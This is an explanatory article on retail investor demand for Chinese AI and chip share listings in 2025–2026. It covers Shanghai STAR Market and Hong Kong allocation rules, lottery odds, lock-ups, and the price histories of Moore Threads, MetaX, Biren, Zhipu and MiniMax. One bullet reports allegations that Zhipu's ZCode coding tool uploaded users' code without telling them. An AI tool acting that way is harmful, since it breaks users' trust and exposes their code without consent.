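# Retail investors and the Chinese AI share listings of mid-2026

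## What was reported in July 2026, and how new shares are sold to the public

In the summer of 2026, several Chinese technology companies held initial public offerings (IPOs) in Shanghai and Hong Kong. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. On 30 July, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (CNA) reported in *China's AI IPO wave fuels retail frenzy as investors anticipate more listings* (2026) that the wave of artificial intelligence (AI) listings was drawing renewed interest from investors. CNA said the companies wanted capital to pay for growth and that many were still losing money. Retail investors are individuals who invest their own money, as opposed to funds, banks and insurers. The press used "AI listings" loosely to include makers of memory chips, optical parts and robots as well as developers of AI models.

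Two weeks before CNA used the word "frenzy", Liu (2026) had used it in *CXMT's mega IPO draws frenzy from retail investors to DeepSeek founder's fund* to describe the offering by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips. The evidence for a frenzy is mostly how many people applied, how many shares they asked for compared with the number on sale, and how far the price jumped on the first day. All three depend heavily on how an exchange sells new shares. In Shanghai, for instance, applying is free, so a very large number of applications is less surprising than it sounds.

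Companies raised more than $54 billion in Hong Kong and Shanghai between January and late August 2026, about 21% of the world total, according to data from the financial firm LSEG in ABC News' *AI and robotics drive an IPO boom in China* (2026). They raised a little over $46 billion in all of 2025. Both totals cover every industry and include secondary listings, so AI companies account for only part of them. Technology companies had raised just $3.1 billion on mainland exchanges by the end of June, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026), and CXMT alone then raised more than $8.6 billion in July.

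### Shanghai: setting the price

The STAR Market is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, opened in 2019. Its shares are A-shares, meaning shares in mainland companies that trade in yuan on a mainland exchange. CXMT and the robot maker Unitree, which listed there in August, were the two largest Shanghai listings of the summer. CXMT's filings include enough figures to show each stage of a share sale.

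Individuals have no say in the price. The company and its underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale, set it by asking professional institutions what they would pay. These include securities firms, fund managers, insurers, qualified foreign investors and private funds. Under the underwriting rules of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025), a company that has not yet made a profit must set its price this way rather than announce one itself. It must also publish a special risk notice before individuals apply for shares.

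Each institution submits prices and quantities for the accounts it manages. It may name at most three different prices, and the highest may be no more than 20% above the lowest. The underwriters then remove the highest-priced bids, up to 3% of the total quantity, and agree on a price with the company based on the remaining bids. An institution cannot buy shares if its bid was removed or was below the final price. So an institution that wants shares has to consider what others will bid, which may differ from what it thinks the company is worth.

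In CXMT's case the bids ran from 7.26 yuan a share to 65.19 yuan, according to Caixin's *长鑫科技8.66元发行 预计超募2倍* (2026). The price came out at 8.66 yuan, very near the bottom. (Whether rules like these hold offer prices down, and so produce the first-day jumps, is a dispute that a later section takes up.)

### Shanghai: dividing the shares

A company may first set shares aside for strategic investors, such as business partners, large insurers, state funds and its own senior staff. They commit to buying at whatever the final price is and agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. In an offering of 400 million shares or more, up to 35 strategic investors can together take up to half the shares. On the STAR Market, a subsidiary of the sponsoring bank must also buy between 2% and 5% of the offering and hold it for two years.

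The remaining shares go to institutions and individuals. Institutions initially get at least 70% of these, or at least 80% if the company will have more than 400 million shares after the sale or has yet to make a profit. The retail tranche, the part reserved for individuals, therefore starts at no more than 30%, or no more than 20% for AI companies that have yet to make a profit.

Heavy demand from individuals then triggers a clawback, a transfer of shares from the institutions to the retail tranche. If individuals apply for more than 50 times the shares available to them, the transfer is 5% of the offering, excluding the strategic investors' part. Above 100 times, it is 10%. These transfers are modest compared with those on Shanghai's main board, where older and larger companies tend to list and the same thresholds trigger transfers of 20% and 40%.

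CXMT's retail tranche grew by far more than the clawback alone added. Strategic investors received about half of the shares set aside for them, and nearly all the rest went to individuals. The underwriters also sold extra shares, all to individuals, through an over-allotment option. This option lets them sell up to 15% more shares than planned and buy shares back in the market if the price falls to the offer price or lower in the first 30 days. The figures are from CXMT's (2026) allotment filing.

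| Step in CXMT's offering | Shares added to the retail tranche | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial retail tranche | 669 million | 669 million |
| Shares left over from the strategic investors' part | 1,677 million | 2,346 million |
| Over-allotment | 1,003 million | 3,349 million |
| Clawback from institutions | 502 million | 3,851 million |

The retail tranche of this STAR Market sale began with 10% of the shares. By the end, individuals had almost six times the number first set aside for them, or about half of the enlarged offering.

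### Shanghai: the lottery

Individuals get their shares by lottery, which is open only to investors who already own Shanghai shares. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's rulebook for the lottery, *上海市场首次公开发行股票网上发行实施细则* (2025), requires an average holding of at least 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) in freely tradable shares over the 20 trading days ending two days before applications open. Each full 5,000 yuan of holdings entitles the investor to one lottery number, which is a request for 500 shares. No one may apply for more than a thousandth of the shares initially set aside for retail investors.

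Investors applying for STAR Market shares must also meet suitability rules that the main board does not impose. When the STAR Market opened in 2019, an individual needed 500,000 yuan in securities and cash accounts and two years of trading experience. This keeps out most small savers, so the retail investors in a STAR offering already own a fair amount of stock.

The exchange adds up an investor's holdings across all accounts in the same name, but only one account may apply, and only its first application counts. Brokers may not accept a standing instruction to enter a client in every lottery, so the client has to decide each time. An institution that took part in setting a share's price cannot enter the lottery for that share.

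The timetable is short. CXMT's ran like this:

- **16 July:** investors applied during trading hours, at the fixed price, without paying anything. The exchange gave out the lottery numbers in one consecutive series.
- **17 July:** the underwriters held the draw.
- **20 July:** winners learned the result and had until the end of the day to have the money in their accounts, 4,330 yuan for each winning number.
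- **27 July:** the shares began trading.

The rule that applicants pay only after winning shapes demand more than any other feature. Applicants tie up no cash and pay no interest. The same holdings count in full for every offering on a given day, so entering one lottery does not prevent an investor from entering another. Anyone who qualifies and expects the price to rise therefore has no reason to apply for less than the maximum.

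Investors who win shares but don't pay for them face a mild penalty. Anyone who does this three times within 12 months may not enter again for six months. The underwriters buy the unpaid shares. Winners of CXMT shares left about 6.6 million unpaid out of 3.85 billion, or 0.17%, according to National Business Daily's *长鑫科技：网上投资者放弃认购658.62万股* (2026).

### Shanghai: the first days of trading

A STAR Market share can normally rise or fall by no more than 20% in a day, but new shares are exempt for their first five trading days. A first-day gain of several hundred per cent is possible only because of this exemption. The limit applies from the sixth day, so a steep fall after that has to spread over several trading days. CXMT (2026) warned investors about the exemption in its listing announcement and cautioned them against following the crowd into new shares.

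Few shares can be traded at first. CXMT's earlier shareholders may not sell for 12 or 36 months, and its strategic investors may not sell for 12 to 36. Institutions had to hold 70% of the shares they bought for six months, the minimum in any offering of 10 billion yuan or more that includes an institutional lock-up. Lottery winners face no lock-up. Only 6.7% of CXMT's shares were therefore free to trade on the first day, and about 86% of those had gone to the retail tranche. In an offering structured this way, most of the people who can sell on the first day are lottery winners, and the price that morning depends on how many of them sell.

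### Hong Kong

Companies listing in Hong Kong sell some of their new shares to individuals through a "public offer", while their banks place the rest with institutions. An applicant needs no existing shareholding or minimum wealth. Brokers and banks want the full value of the application covered when the client applies, and they refund any money not spent on shares.

Much of that money can be borrowed. If a broker lends nine dollars for every dollar the client puts in, an investor with HK$10,000 can apply for HK$100,000 of shares, and the full amount counts towards total demand. The loan lasts a few days, and if the allotment is tiny, the broker gets most of the money straight back. The investor's main risk is that interest and fees exceed the profit on a handful of shares. Cheap loans can therefore increase demand a great deal even when investors are not much keener on the company.

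The exchange's operator, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing, changed the allocation rules on 4 August 2025. Under the new rules, a company chooses between two methods. The first starts the public offer at 5% of the shares, and a clawback raises it to 15% once individuals have applied for 15 times the shares available, 25% at 50 times and 35% at 100 times. The second fixes the public offer in advance at between 10% and 60%, with no clawback. Companies that list under the exchange's chapter for specialist technology firms, such as chip designers and AI developers that may have little revenue, follow a separate scale. Their public offer starts at 5% and rises to 10% at 10 times and to a maximum of 20% at 50 times.

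The choice matters to small investors because, when the public offer is fixed at 10%, individuals get no extra shares even if demand is several thousand times the number on offer.

Cornerstone investors are Hong Kong's counterpart to Shanghai's strategic investors. Before the sale, they agree to buy a set amount at the final price and hold it for at least six months, and the company names them in its prospectus. Their presence can reassure other buyers, and it also takes shares out of circulation. Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 with cornerstone investors including 3W Fund, Qiming Venture Partners and Ping An Life Insurance, according to a news story carried by LexisNexis.

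Once trading starts, Hong Kong has no daily price limit of the Shanghai kind, for new shares or old.

### Why the two cities' figures do not compare

The subscription multiple is the number of shares that individuals apply for, divided by the number available in the retail tranche. The clawback adds shares to that tranche, which lowers the multiple. CXMT's fell from 244 to 212.

In Shanghai, the winning rate is the chance that a single lottery number wins. It equals 1 divided by the final multiple, so a multiple of 212 gives a rate of about 0.47%. CXMT's filing also includes a provisional rate of 0.41%, from before the clawback.

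In Hong Kong, Biren's retail tranche drew applications for more than 2,300 times the shares available, Fortune (2026) reported. That is nearly ten times CXMT's multiple before clawback, but it does not mean individuals wanted Biren ten times as much.

Part of the gap is in the denominator. Take an invented offering of 100 million shares by a loss-making company, with no strategic or cornerstone investors, in which individuals apply for 10 billion shares:

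| Where it lists | Retail tranche at the start | Multiple before clawback | Retail tranche after clawback | Multiple after clawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai STAR Market | 20 million | 500 | 30 million | 333 |
| Hong Kong, standard clawback | 5 million | 2,000 | 35 million | 286 |
| Hong Kong, specialist technology | 5 million | 2,000 | 20 million | 500 |

Demand is the same in every row, but before clawback the Hong Kong offering looks four times as oversubscribed as the Shanghai one. After clawback it can look less oversubscribed than Shanghai's, depending on which Hong Kong rules the company lists under.

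The numerators differ too, which is probably the bigger problem. In Shanghai, existing shareholdings cap how many shares each person can apply for, and since applying is free, nearly everyone should apply for the maximum. The multiple there is roughly a count of the eligible shareholders who applied, weighted by how much stock they own. In Hong Kong, applicants are limited by their cash and credit, so the multiple changes with brokers' loan terms. A rise in either multiple could reflect enthusiasm for the company, but it could also come from a rising stock market in Shanghai, which gives shareholders more lottery numbers, or from cheaper borrowing in Hong Kong.

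A Hong Kong subscription multiple also does not give an individual's odds of receiving shares. The company publishes a table showing what each size of application receives, and small applications usually receive proportionally more than large ones, so a multiple of 2,300 does not mean that a small applicant has one chance in 2,300.

### What a winning rate means for one applicant

The odds are easier to work out in Shanghai. An applicant who owns 500,000 yuan of Shanghai shares gets 100 lottery numbers. At a winning rate of 0.41%, each number has a 99.59% chance of losing, so the chance that all 100 lose is 0.9959 to the power of 100, or about 66%. The applicant therefore has about a 34% chance of at least one allotment. At CXMT's final rate of 0.4714%, the chance is about 38%.

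This calculation treats the 100 numbers as independent draws, which they are not quite. Lin's numbers are consecutive, and the draw picks winning final digits that are usually spaced well apart, so neighbouring numbers seldom win together. This makes multiple wins less likely than the calculation assumes, so the true chance of winning at least one allotment is probably a little higher. It cannot be above 47%, because 100 numbers win 0.47 allotments on average.

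Chinese newspapers often invert the rate and report the holdings needed for one win. For CXMT that was 212 numbers, or 1.06 million yuan of Shanghai shares (about $156,000), according to National Business Daily's *中签率0.4714%，对打新友好！长鑫科技IPO创下两项纪录*. This is also an average, and by the same arithmetic as before, someone with exactly 212 numbers had about a 63% chance of winning at least once.

CXMT's winning rate of 0.4714% was also the highest in the STAR Market's history. Unitree's rate a few weeks later was the lowest, at 0.018%, according to ARC Group's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?*. With the same 100 numbers, Lin would have had less than a 2% chance of getting any Unitree shares.

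## Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren: the AI chip listings of the previous winter

Investors who applied for CXMT shares in July 2026 had recent listings to compare it with. Three Chinese designers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, had gone public over four weeks the previous winter. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. The American company Nvidia was losing sales in China because of trade restrictions, and investors hoped that domestic firms would gain them. All three Chinese companies were losing money when they listed.

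### Moore Threads

Zhang Jianzhong, a former Nvidia executive in China, founded Moore Threads in Beijing in 2020. The company sold 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each and raised 8 billion yuan ($1.13 billion). The offer price valued the company at 123 times its 2024 sales, RTHK (2025) reported, so it was not obviously low.

Individuals applied for more than 4,000 times the Moore Threads shares available to them before clawback, according to Yahoo Finance's *Moore Threads' IPO frenzy energises China's home-grown GPU drive* (2025). After clawback the multiple was about 2,750, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025). The figures are consistent because the largest clawback for a loss-making company cuts the multiple by a third.

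The winning rate was 0.036% per lottery number, and owning a lot of stock hardly improved an applicant's chances. The initial retail tranche was at most 14 million shares, so Shanghai's cap on applications allowed each person no more than 28 lottery numbers. Even an applicant at the cap had only about a 1% chance of winning any shares, so almost everyone who wanted them had to buy them once trading began.

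Moore Threads began trading on 5 December at 650 yuan. The shares peaked at 688 yuan and closed at 600.50, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads makes record IPO debut as China's AI chip fever rages*. Some reports quoted a rise of 502%, which was the gain at the intraday peak. The first-day return was 425%, the largest for any mainland IPO above $1 billion since China's 2019 listing reforms. The previous record was 202%, which the chipmaker SMIC set in 2020.

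The shares from one winning lottery number cost 57,140 yuan and had gained about 243,000 yuan ($34,000) by the first close. Before the debut, Sinolink Securities, a Chinese broker, had set a target price of 182 yuan a share, less than a third of that day's closing price.

The price kept rising until the fifth trading day, when it peaked at 941.08 yuan, according to Yicai's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker's First Share Unlock* (2026). That was the last day before Shanghai's 20% daily price limit began to apply to the stock.

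### MetaX

MetaX listed 12 days after Moore Threads. Former AMD executives founded the company in 2020, and in 2024 it lost 1.4 billion yuan on sales of 743 million yuan. It sold 40.1 million shares at 104.66 yuan each, raising about 4.2 billion yuan ($596 million), according to *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut* (Dou, 2025).

Sharecast News (2025) reported that retail demand for MetaX was again more than 4,000 times the shares available. That figure must be from before clawback, because the final winning rate of 0.0335% implies a multiple of about 2,990. The odds were slightly worse than for Moore Threads. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, attributed the high hopes for MetaX's debut to the performance of Moore Threads, which by 12 December was trading 613% above its offer price.

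MetaX opened at 700 yuan on 17 December, reached 895 yuan (up 755%) and closed at 829.90 yuan (up 693%). The profit on a winning number at the close was about 363,000 yuan ($51,000).

In a news report that teiss carried, Yang Tingwu, a fund manager at Tongheng Investment, called the listing another Chinese IPO that "turns a crow into a phoenix". Yang said the price was probably the highest the shares would reach for five years, and that the listing created "huge arbitrage opportunities" for investors who had bought in before the IPO.

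### Biren

Biren's debut was much calmer, though very strong for Hong Kong. Zhang Wen, a former president of the AI company SenseTime, founded Biren in Shanghai in 2019. The US government put it on a trade restriction list in 2023, and the company lost 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Biren priced its shares at HK$19.60, the top of its range, and raised $717 million.

Biren's retail subscription multiple of more than 2,300 was almost certainly calculated before clawback. Its shares rose by nearly 119% during the first day and closed at HK$34.46, up 76%. *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) reports that this was the best first-day return for a Hong Kong offering of at least $700 million since that of the video app Kuaishou in early 2021, and that the average for such offerings between 2020 and 2025 was nearly 23%.

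A Biren allotment was also worth far less. According to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's article *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026), Biren attracted more than 400,000 retail investors and listed under the exchange's chapter for specialist technology firms. That chapter caps the public offer at 20% of the offering, which for Biren was about HK$1.1 billion of shares. If the summary is right, the average allotment was at most about HK$2,800, and the average profit at the first close about HK$2,100 ($270).

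In Shanghai, by contrast, at most about 42,000 Moore Threads lottery numbers could have won, and the holder of each winning number made $34,000. The lottery gave very large profits to a few investors, which made good newspaper stories, while Hong Kong's system gave small gains to many more people.

### What the record looked like in July

Biren reached its highest price on 25 June 2026, HK$70.75, which was more than twice its first close. MetaX reached a record 1,033 yuan on 13 July, according to *沐曦股份下周解禁68亿，机构大幅浮盈，会否重演摩尔线程解禁日表现？* (Wei, 2026). Yang's forecast had held for less than seven months. Applications for CXMT shares opened on 16 July.

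Moore Threads had fallen from its December peak, but on 9 August its shares were still about 420% above their offer price, according to Dina (2026) in *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*. That was almost exactly where they had closed on their first day of trading.

By the time the summer's listings began, winning an allotment in any of the three had been extremely profitable. Investors who bought at the first close had also done well with MetaX and Biren, and had roughly broken even with Moore Threads. Retail investors could easily have concluded that an AI chip share was worth buying even after it had risen several hundred per cent, though how many of the July applicants reasoned this way is unknown. Applying in Shanghai was free, so the profits on earlier allotments were enough reason to apply there.

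### The fall after July

Biren sold more shares soon after its share price peaked. On 8 July it completed a sale of 153 million new shares to selected investors at HK$46.20, raising HK$7.1 billion, more than its IPO had raised. In October it sold another 130 million at HK$31.08. On 3 November the shares closed at HK$18.18, according to China Economic Net's *壁仞科技港股创新低 共募167亿港元市值4个月蒸发1435亿* (2026). They had lost 74% since June and were below the IPO price.

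In Shanghai, the press watched the dates on which lock-ups ended. These releases were large compared with the number of shares already trading, and there were three of them between September and early December:

- **Moore Threads, 7 September:** institutions became free to sell 25.8 million shares that they had bought in the offering. The price fell by the daily limit of 20%, to 415.48 yuan.
- **MetaX, 17 September:** the release increased the number of tradable shares by 75%. The price rose 14.4% to 546.50 yuan, although five institutions together sold over 2 billion yuan more than they bought, according to Eastmoney's *解禁日股价暴涨 沐曦股份遭5家机构净卖出逾20亿* (2026).
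- **Moore Threads, 7 December:** early shareholders and strategic investors became free to sell 186 million shares, nearly 40% of the company. The price hit a record low of 249.23 yuan in the morning and then recovered to close at 285.05, up 4.6%.

The price rose on two of the three release days. The releases may still have pushed the price down earlier, because everyone knew the dates and could sell beforehand. MetaX fell by a third between 1 and 14 September (Zheng, 2026, *沐曦股份迎限售股解禁压力测试，盘中一度涨超5%*). Moore Threads fell by about 11% in the week to 4 December.

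Moore Threads and some of its shareholders also tried to calm the market before the December lock-up release. Several state-owned investors said they had no plans to sell for now, and the company had announced a buyback of 500 million to 1 billion yuan of its shares at up to 511 yuan each, Caixin reported. The buyback was small compared with the 50.7 billion yuan of shares coming out of lock-up.

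Early investors had a strong incentive to sell. One fund had paid about 1.9 million yuan for its stake in 2020, and Yicai valued the part it still held at 4.8 billion yuan. Turnover on 7 December was 9.9 billion yuan, the highest in the company's history, but the figure doesn't show how much of the selling came from holders who had just become free to sell.

Lock-ups are probably only part of the explanation. Biren's shares fell further from their peak than those of either Shanghai company, under different rules, although its own share sales also increased supply. The first-day prices, such as that of Moore Threads, also assumed enormous growth.

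Moore Threads was worth 282 billion yuan at the close of its first trading day. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.74 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Buyers at that price were therefore paying more than 160 times the company's 2025 revenue.

A year later the company was worth about 134 billion yuan, roughly 26 times the 5.2 billion yuan of sales that the broker Guotai Haitong forecast for 2026. People who bought at the first close because they expected the business to grow fast had lost half their money, even though sales more than tripled over the same year if the forecast is right.

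Profits are harder to judge. Moore Threads made a net profit of 38 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but lost 131 million excluding one-off items. MetaX reported a profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of the year, but would have made a loss without one-off gains of 661 million. Guotai Haitong was still optimistic in December. It valued Moore Threads at 100 times forecast earnings, which gave a target price of 663 yuan, above the first close.

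### Returns to winners and to first-day buyers

The latest MetaX price here, about 390 yuan, is an estimate. Yicai's *12月解禁4771亿元* (2026) valued the shares due for release on 17 December at 4.253 billion yuan, using the closing price on 27 November, and Zheng puts the number of shares at 10.919 million. The estimated price is about 270% above the offer price, which is consistent with Yicai's report that the holders' gain was above 200%.

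| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Biren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail multiple before clawback | over 4,000 | over 4,000 | over 2,300 |
| Offer price | 114.28 yuan | 104.66 yuan | HK$19.60 |
| First-day intraday peak | +502% | +755% | +119% |
| First close | 600.50 yuan (+425%) | 829.90 yuan (+693%) | HK$34.46 (+76%) |
| Record high | 941.08 yuan | 1,033 yuan | HK$70.75 |
| Latest price (2026) | 285.05 yuan (7 December) | about 390 yuan (27 November) | HK$18.18 (3 November) |
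| Return since the offer | +149% | about +270% | −7% |
| Return since the first close | −53% | about −53% | −47% |

Someone who bought any of the three stocks at its first close and held on lost about half their money, although the debuts were very different in size. The dates in the table are up to five weeks apart, so the three losses are similar partly by luck.

Allotment winners did far better in Shanghai, where they had more than doubled their money even after the fall. In all three listings, winners would have done better by selling on the first day. A Moore Threads winner who held until 7 December 2026 had a profit of about 85,000 yuan per winning number, compared with 243,000 yuan at the first close. People who bought near the top did worst and had lost between 60% and 75%.

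MetaX's price is the least settled of the three. Only about 8% of its shares could trade in early December, and the release of more shares on 17 December was due to raise that to about 11%. The tradable proportion of Moore Threads' shares had just risen from 12% to 51%.

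## Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot: the developers of AI models

Biren was the first Chinese AI or chip company to list in Hong Kong in January. By the end of the month six had listed, raising a total of $3.6 billion, The Wire China (2026) reported. About a third of that went to Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which listed on 8 January, and MiniMax, which listed on 9 January. Both develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

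Few other listed companies had AI models as their main business. Most large Chinese models belong to groups such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose share prices depend mainly on other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. The AI-generated summary of Caixin's article on the January listings attributes part of the excitement to this scarcity.

Zhipu's shares later rose to more than 25 times their offer price and then lost almost 90% of their peak value. The small number of shares that could trade explains the biggest moves better than the number of people who applied in January, which explains little because those moves came about five months after the IPO.

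### The January offerings

Zhipu, based in Beijing, sold 37.42 million shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about $558 million. According to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), 20% of the shares went to the public offer, which comes to about 7.5 million shares worth HK$870 million.

That 20% means Zhipu's retail subscription multiple before clawback was at least 50, and it could have been far higher. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed under the exchange's chapter for specialist technology firms, according to the summary of Caixin's article, and the clawback there reaches its 20% maximum when the multiple reaches 50.

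The debut was quiet. On the eve of the listing, an institutional investor said the shares had gained only about 6% in the grey market, where brokers' clients trade new shares before they list on the exchange. On the first day the price briefly dipped to HK$116.10, ten cents (0.1%) below the offer price. TMTPost took this as a sign of caution about Chinese AI companies, but such a small dip is weak evidence for that.

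MiniMax raised $619 million the next day, and its shares rose 109% on their first day of trading. The offering attracted more than 400,000 retail investors, about as many as Biren's, and institutions applied for over 36 times the shares available to them.

As with Biren, the profit per person was small. If MiniMax's public offer was also 20% of the total, it came to about $124 million, or at most $310 for each retail investor, and the average first-day profit was at most about $340.

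### Revenue and losses

Zhipu sells mainly to businesses, which pay to use its models or to have applications built on them. MiniMax gets over 70% of its revenue from consumers, through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Its best-known apps are Talkie and Xingye, in which people chat with AI companions.

Both were losing several times what they earned:

| | Period | Revenue | Loss |
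|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 2.4 billion yuan |
| Zhipu | all of 2025 | 724 million yuan | 3.18 billion yuan (adjusted) |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | $53.4 million | $512 million |

Zhipu lost about 12.60 yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025, and about 4.40 over the whole year. Accounting may explain some of that improvement, since an adjusted loss leaves out certain items. The growth in sales is clearer, with revenue almost three times as high in the second half as in the first. Zhipu's full-year figures are from Invezz's *Zhipu shares jump 30% after debut earnings fuel China AI buzz* (2026), and the others are from the Caixin summary.

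Zhipu published its annual results at the end of March. Revenue had risen 132%, slightly less than analysts expected, and the adjusted loss had widened 29%. The shares still rose about 30% the next day. Investors seem to have cared much more about growth than about the loss.

Both companies were hard to value. The broker Citic Securities compared MiniMax with OpenAI and Anthropic and valued it at 30 times its expected 2026 sales, well below its market value at the time. Chu Yen-Min, chairman of KGI Investment Advisory, warned that investors had no good framework for valuing these companies and that new technology could quickly make them obsolete.

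### How Zhipu reached HK$2,980

After the IPO, only 11.74 million of Zhipu's roughly 440 million shares, or 2.7%, could be traded, not counting any over-allotment. Existing shareholders could not yet sell their shares. Cornerstone investors had taken 25.68 million of the 37.42 million new shares and could not sell them until July.

Individuals had received about 7.5 million Zhipu shares in the public offer, nearly two thirds of the shares that could be traded at first. Lottery winners were in a similar position when CXMT listed in Shanghai. It is unclear how long Zhipu's small shareholders kept their shares, but in January other buyers depended mostly on them to sell.

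Zhipu's share price had reached HK$1,993 by 29 May. It then fell by 45% in two weeks, to HK$1,097, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). MiniMax fell faster over the same fortnight, from a close of about HK$840 to HK$396. The two companies together lost more than HK$400 billion ($51 billion) in market value.

The obvious explanation for the fall was that the cornerstone investors' lock-ups were about to end. FT Chinese's *From scarcity to execution* calculated that the number of freely tradable Zhipu shares would triple on 8 July, but it cautioned against blaming the whole fall on the lock-ups.

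Zhipu's next price move supports that caution, because the shares rose 170% in five trading days although the lock-up dates had not changed. On Monday 15 June they climbed as much as 48% during the day and closed up 33% at HK$1,457. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) reports that Zhipu had just released a new model, GLM-5.2, and that the US government had abruptly ordered American companies to suspend their top models overseas. Both events could reasonably raise expectations of Zhipu's sales, but they came on the same trading day, so it is impossible to tell how much each one mattered.

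A week later, on 22 June, the price rose more than 40% during the day. Yicai attributed the rise to Zhipu's latest model and comments by its founder, Tang Jie, on the gap between Chinese and American models. The shares peaked at HK$2,980, which valued the company at about HK$1.33 trillion ($170 billion). Of the companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index, only Tencent and Alibaba were worth more.

That valuation was around 1,700 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, whereas Moore Threads had closed its first day of trading at about 160 times its 2025 revenue. The 11.74 million tradable shares from Zhipu's IPO were worth HK$35 billion at the peak price, less than 3% of the company's market value.

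Zhipu's shares closed at about HK$2,410 on 22 June and fell to HK$2,052 by the middle of the next morning. Someone who bought at their peak price lost 31% within a day.

Zhipu's high share price was easier to justify than its 2025 accounts suggest. *智谱万亿过山车*, a self-published article posted on the Eastmoney site in October, puts the company's annual recurring revenue at $1 billion, up from $100 million half a year earlier. Companies usually calculate this measure by multiplying current monthly subscription income by 12. The article's author used AI to gather information, although its figures for the lock-up and the July share sale match those in other reports. Even on $1 billion of recurring revenue, the peak price was about 170 times sales.

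### The end of the lock-up, and Zhipu's own share sale

Analysts expected shareholders to sell once the lock-ups ended. The cornerstone holdings in Zhipu and MiniMax were worth more than HK$50 billion, most of it in Zhipu, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startups Zhipu MiniMax face pressure as 50b lock ups expire*. Zhipu's share price had already fallen by more than 20% in a few days and stood at HK$1,610 on 7 July.

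Zhipu's share price rose 13% after the lock-up expired. Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) attributes the rise to pledges by most of the cornerstone investors to keep their holdings. The Eastmoney article puts the proportion at nearly 70% and says the rest made no statement. As with MetaX in September, a large release of shares on a date known in advance did not lower the price that day.

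Zhipu itself was a bigger seller. Within days it placed new shares with selected investors at HK$1,588 each and raised HK$31.41 billion, about $4 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale. It sold about 20 million shares, more than all the shares that could be traded a week earlier, and raised seven times as much as in its IPO. Biren sold new shares in the same week, also soon after its price had peaked.

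Accounts of the following days differ. On 14 July Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026) described Zhipu as resisting a wider fall in technology shares. Goldman Sachs analysts wrote of a "Zhipu moment", after the earlier "DeepSeek moment", when a cheap and capable Chinese model had surprised investors. But National Business Daily reported in headlines that the shares were down nearly 9% at one point on 10 July and more than 9% on 14 July. Both accounts can be true, because a stock this volatile could lose 9% in a morning and still be ahead of the market over a longer period.

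### The fall since July

In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion more by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares later. It sold the new shares at HK$714, less than half the July price, and the market price fell below that on 14 September.

The Eastmoney article lists several pieces of bad news from the same period:

- DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic all cut the prices that they charge developers for access to their models.
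- From 18 September, Zhipu faced allegations that its coding tool, ZCode, had been uploading users' code without telling them. The shares fell for six trading days in a row.
- Zhipu's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, dropped to 26.4% from about 50% a year earlier.

The margin probably matters most for the company's long-term value. The argument for paying 170 times recurring revenue was that sales would grow enough to justify the price. If each yuan of sales leaves half as much to pay for research, sales have to be about twice as high to cover the same research costs.

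More shares were also available. The IPO shares and the two placings add up to roughly 80 million shares that could trade by October, about seven times as many as in January. The article attributes much of both the rise and the fall to this change. This seems to explain the size of the swings, because a modest amount of buying or selling moves the price a long way when so few shares are on the market. The larger supply doesn't explain why the price kept falling after September.

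The shares closed at HK$626.50 on 2 October and had almost halved again by late November. On 24 November they rose 15% in early trading, then fell to HK$329.40 before noon, down 3%, according to National Business Daily's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). The table shows how people who had bought at different times had fared at that price.

| Bought Zhipu at | Price (HK$) | Return to 24 November 2026 |
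|---|---|---|
| January IPO | 116.20 | +183% |
| 29 May, intraday high | 1,993 | −83% |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | −70% |
| 22 June, record high | 2,980 | −89% |
| July placing | 1,588 | −79% |
| September placing | 714 | −54% |
| 2 October, close | 626.50 | −47% |

People who got shares in the IPO had still nearly tripled their money. Almost everyone who bought from late May onwards had lost heavily, including those who bought after the 45% drop in June. The professional investors who bought in the July placing lost 79% in a little over four months, so inexperience can't be the whole reason people bought at these prices.

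Both companies' shares stayed volatile. During trading on 25 November, Zhipu was down more than 10% and MiniMax more than 8%, Yicai reported. On the morning of 2 December, MiniMax was up more than 9% before falling to a 3% loss, and Zhipu was again down more than 10%, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026).

### How much of the buying came from individuals

The best evidence concerns buyers on the mainland. Stock Connect, a trading link between the exchanges, lets mainland investors buy eligible Hong Kong shares through their own brokers. Zhipu was eligible by early October at the latest. Investors using the link then held 37.29 million Zhipu shares, or 14.17% of those listed in Hong Kong. They were still buying as the price fell, adding about 260,000 shares, worth HK$163 million, in the latest period the Eastmoney article covers.

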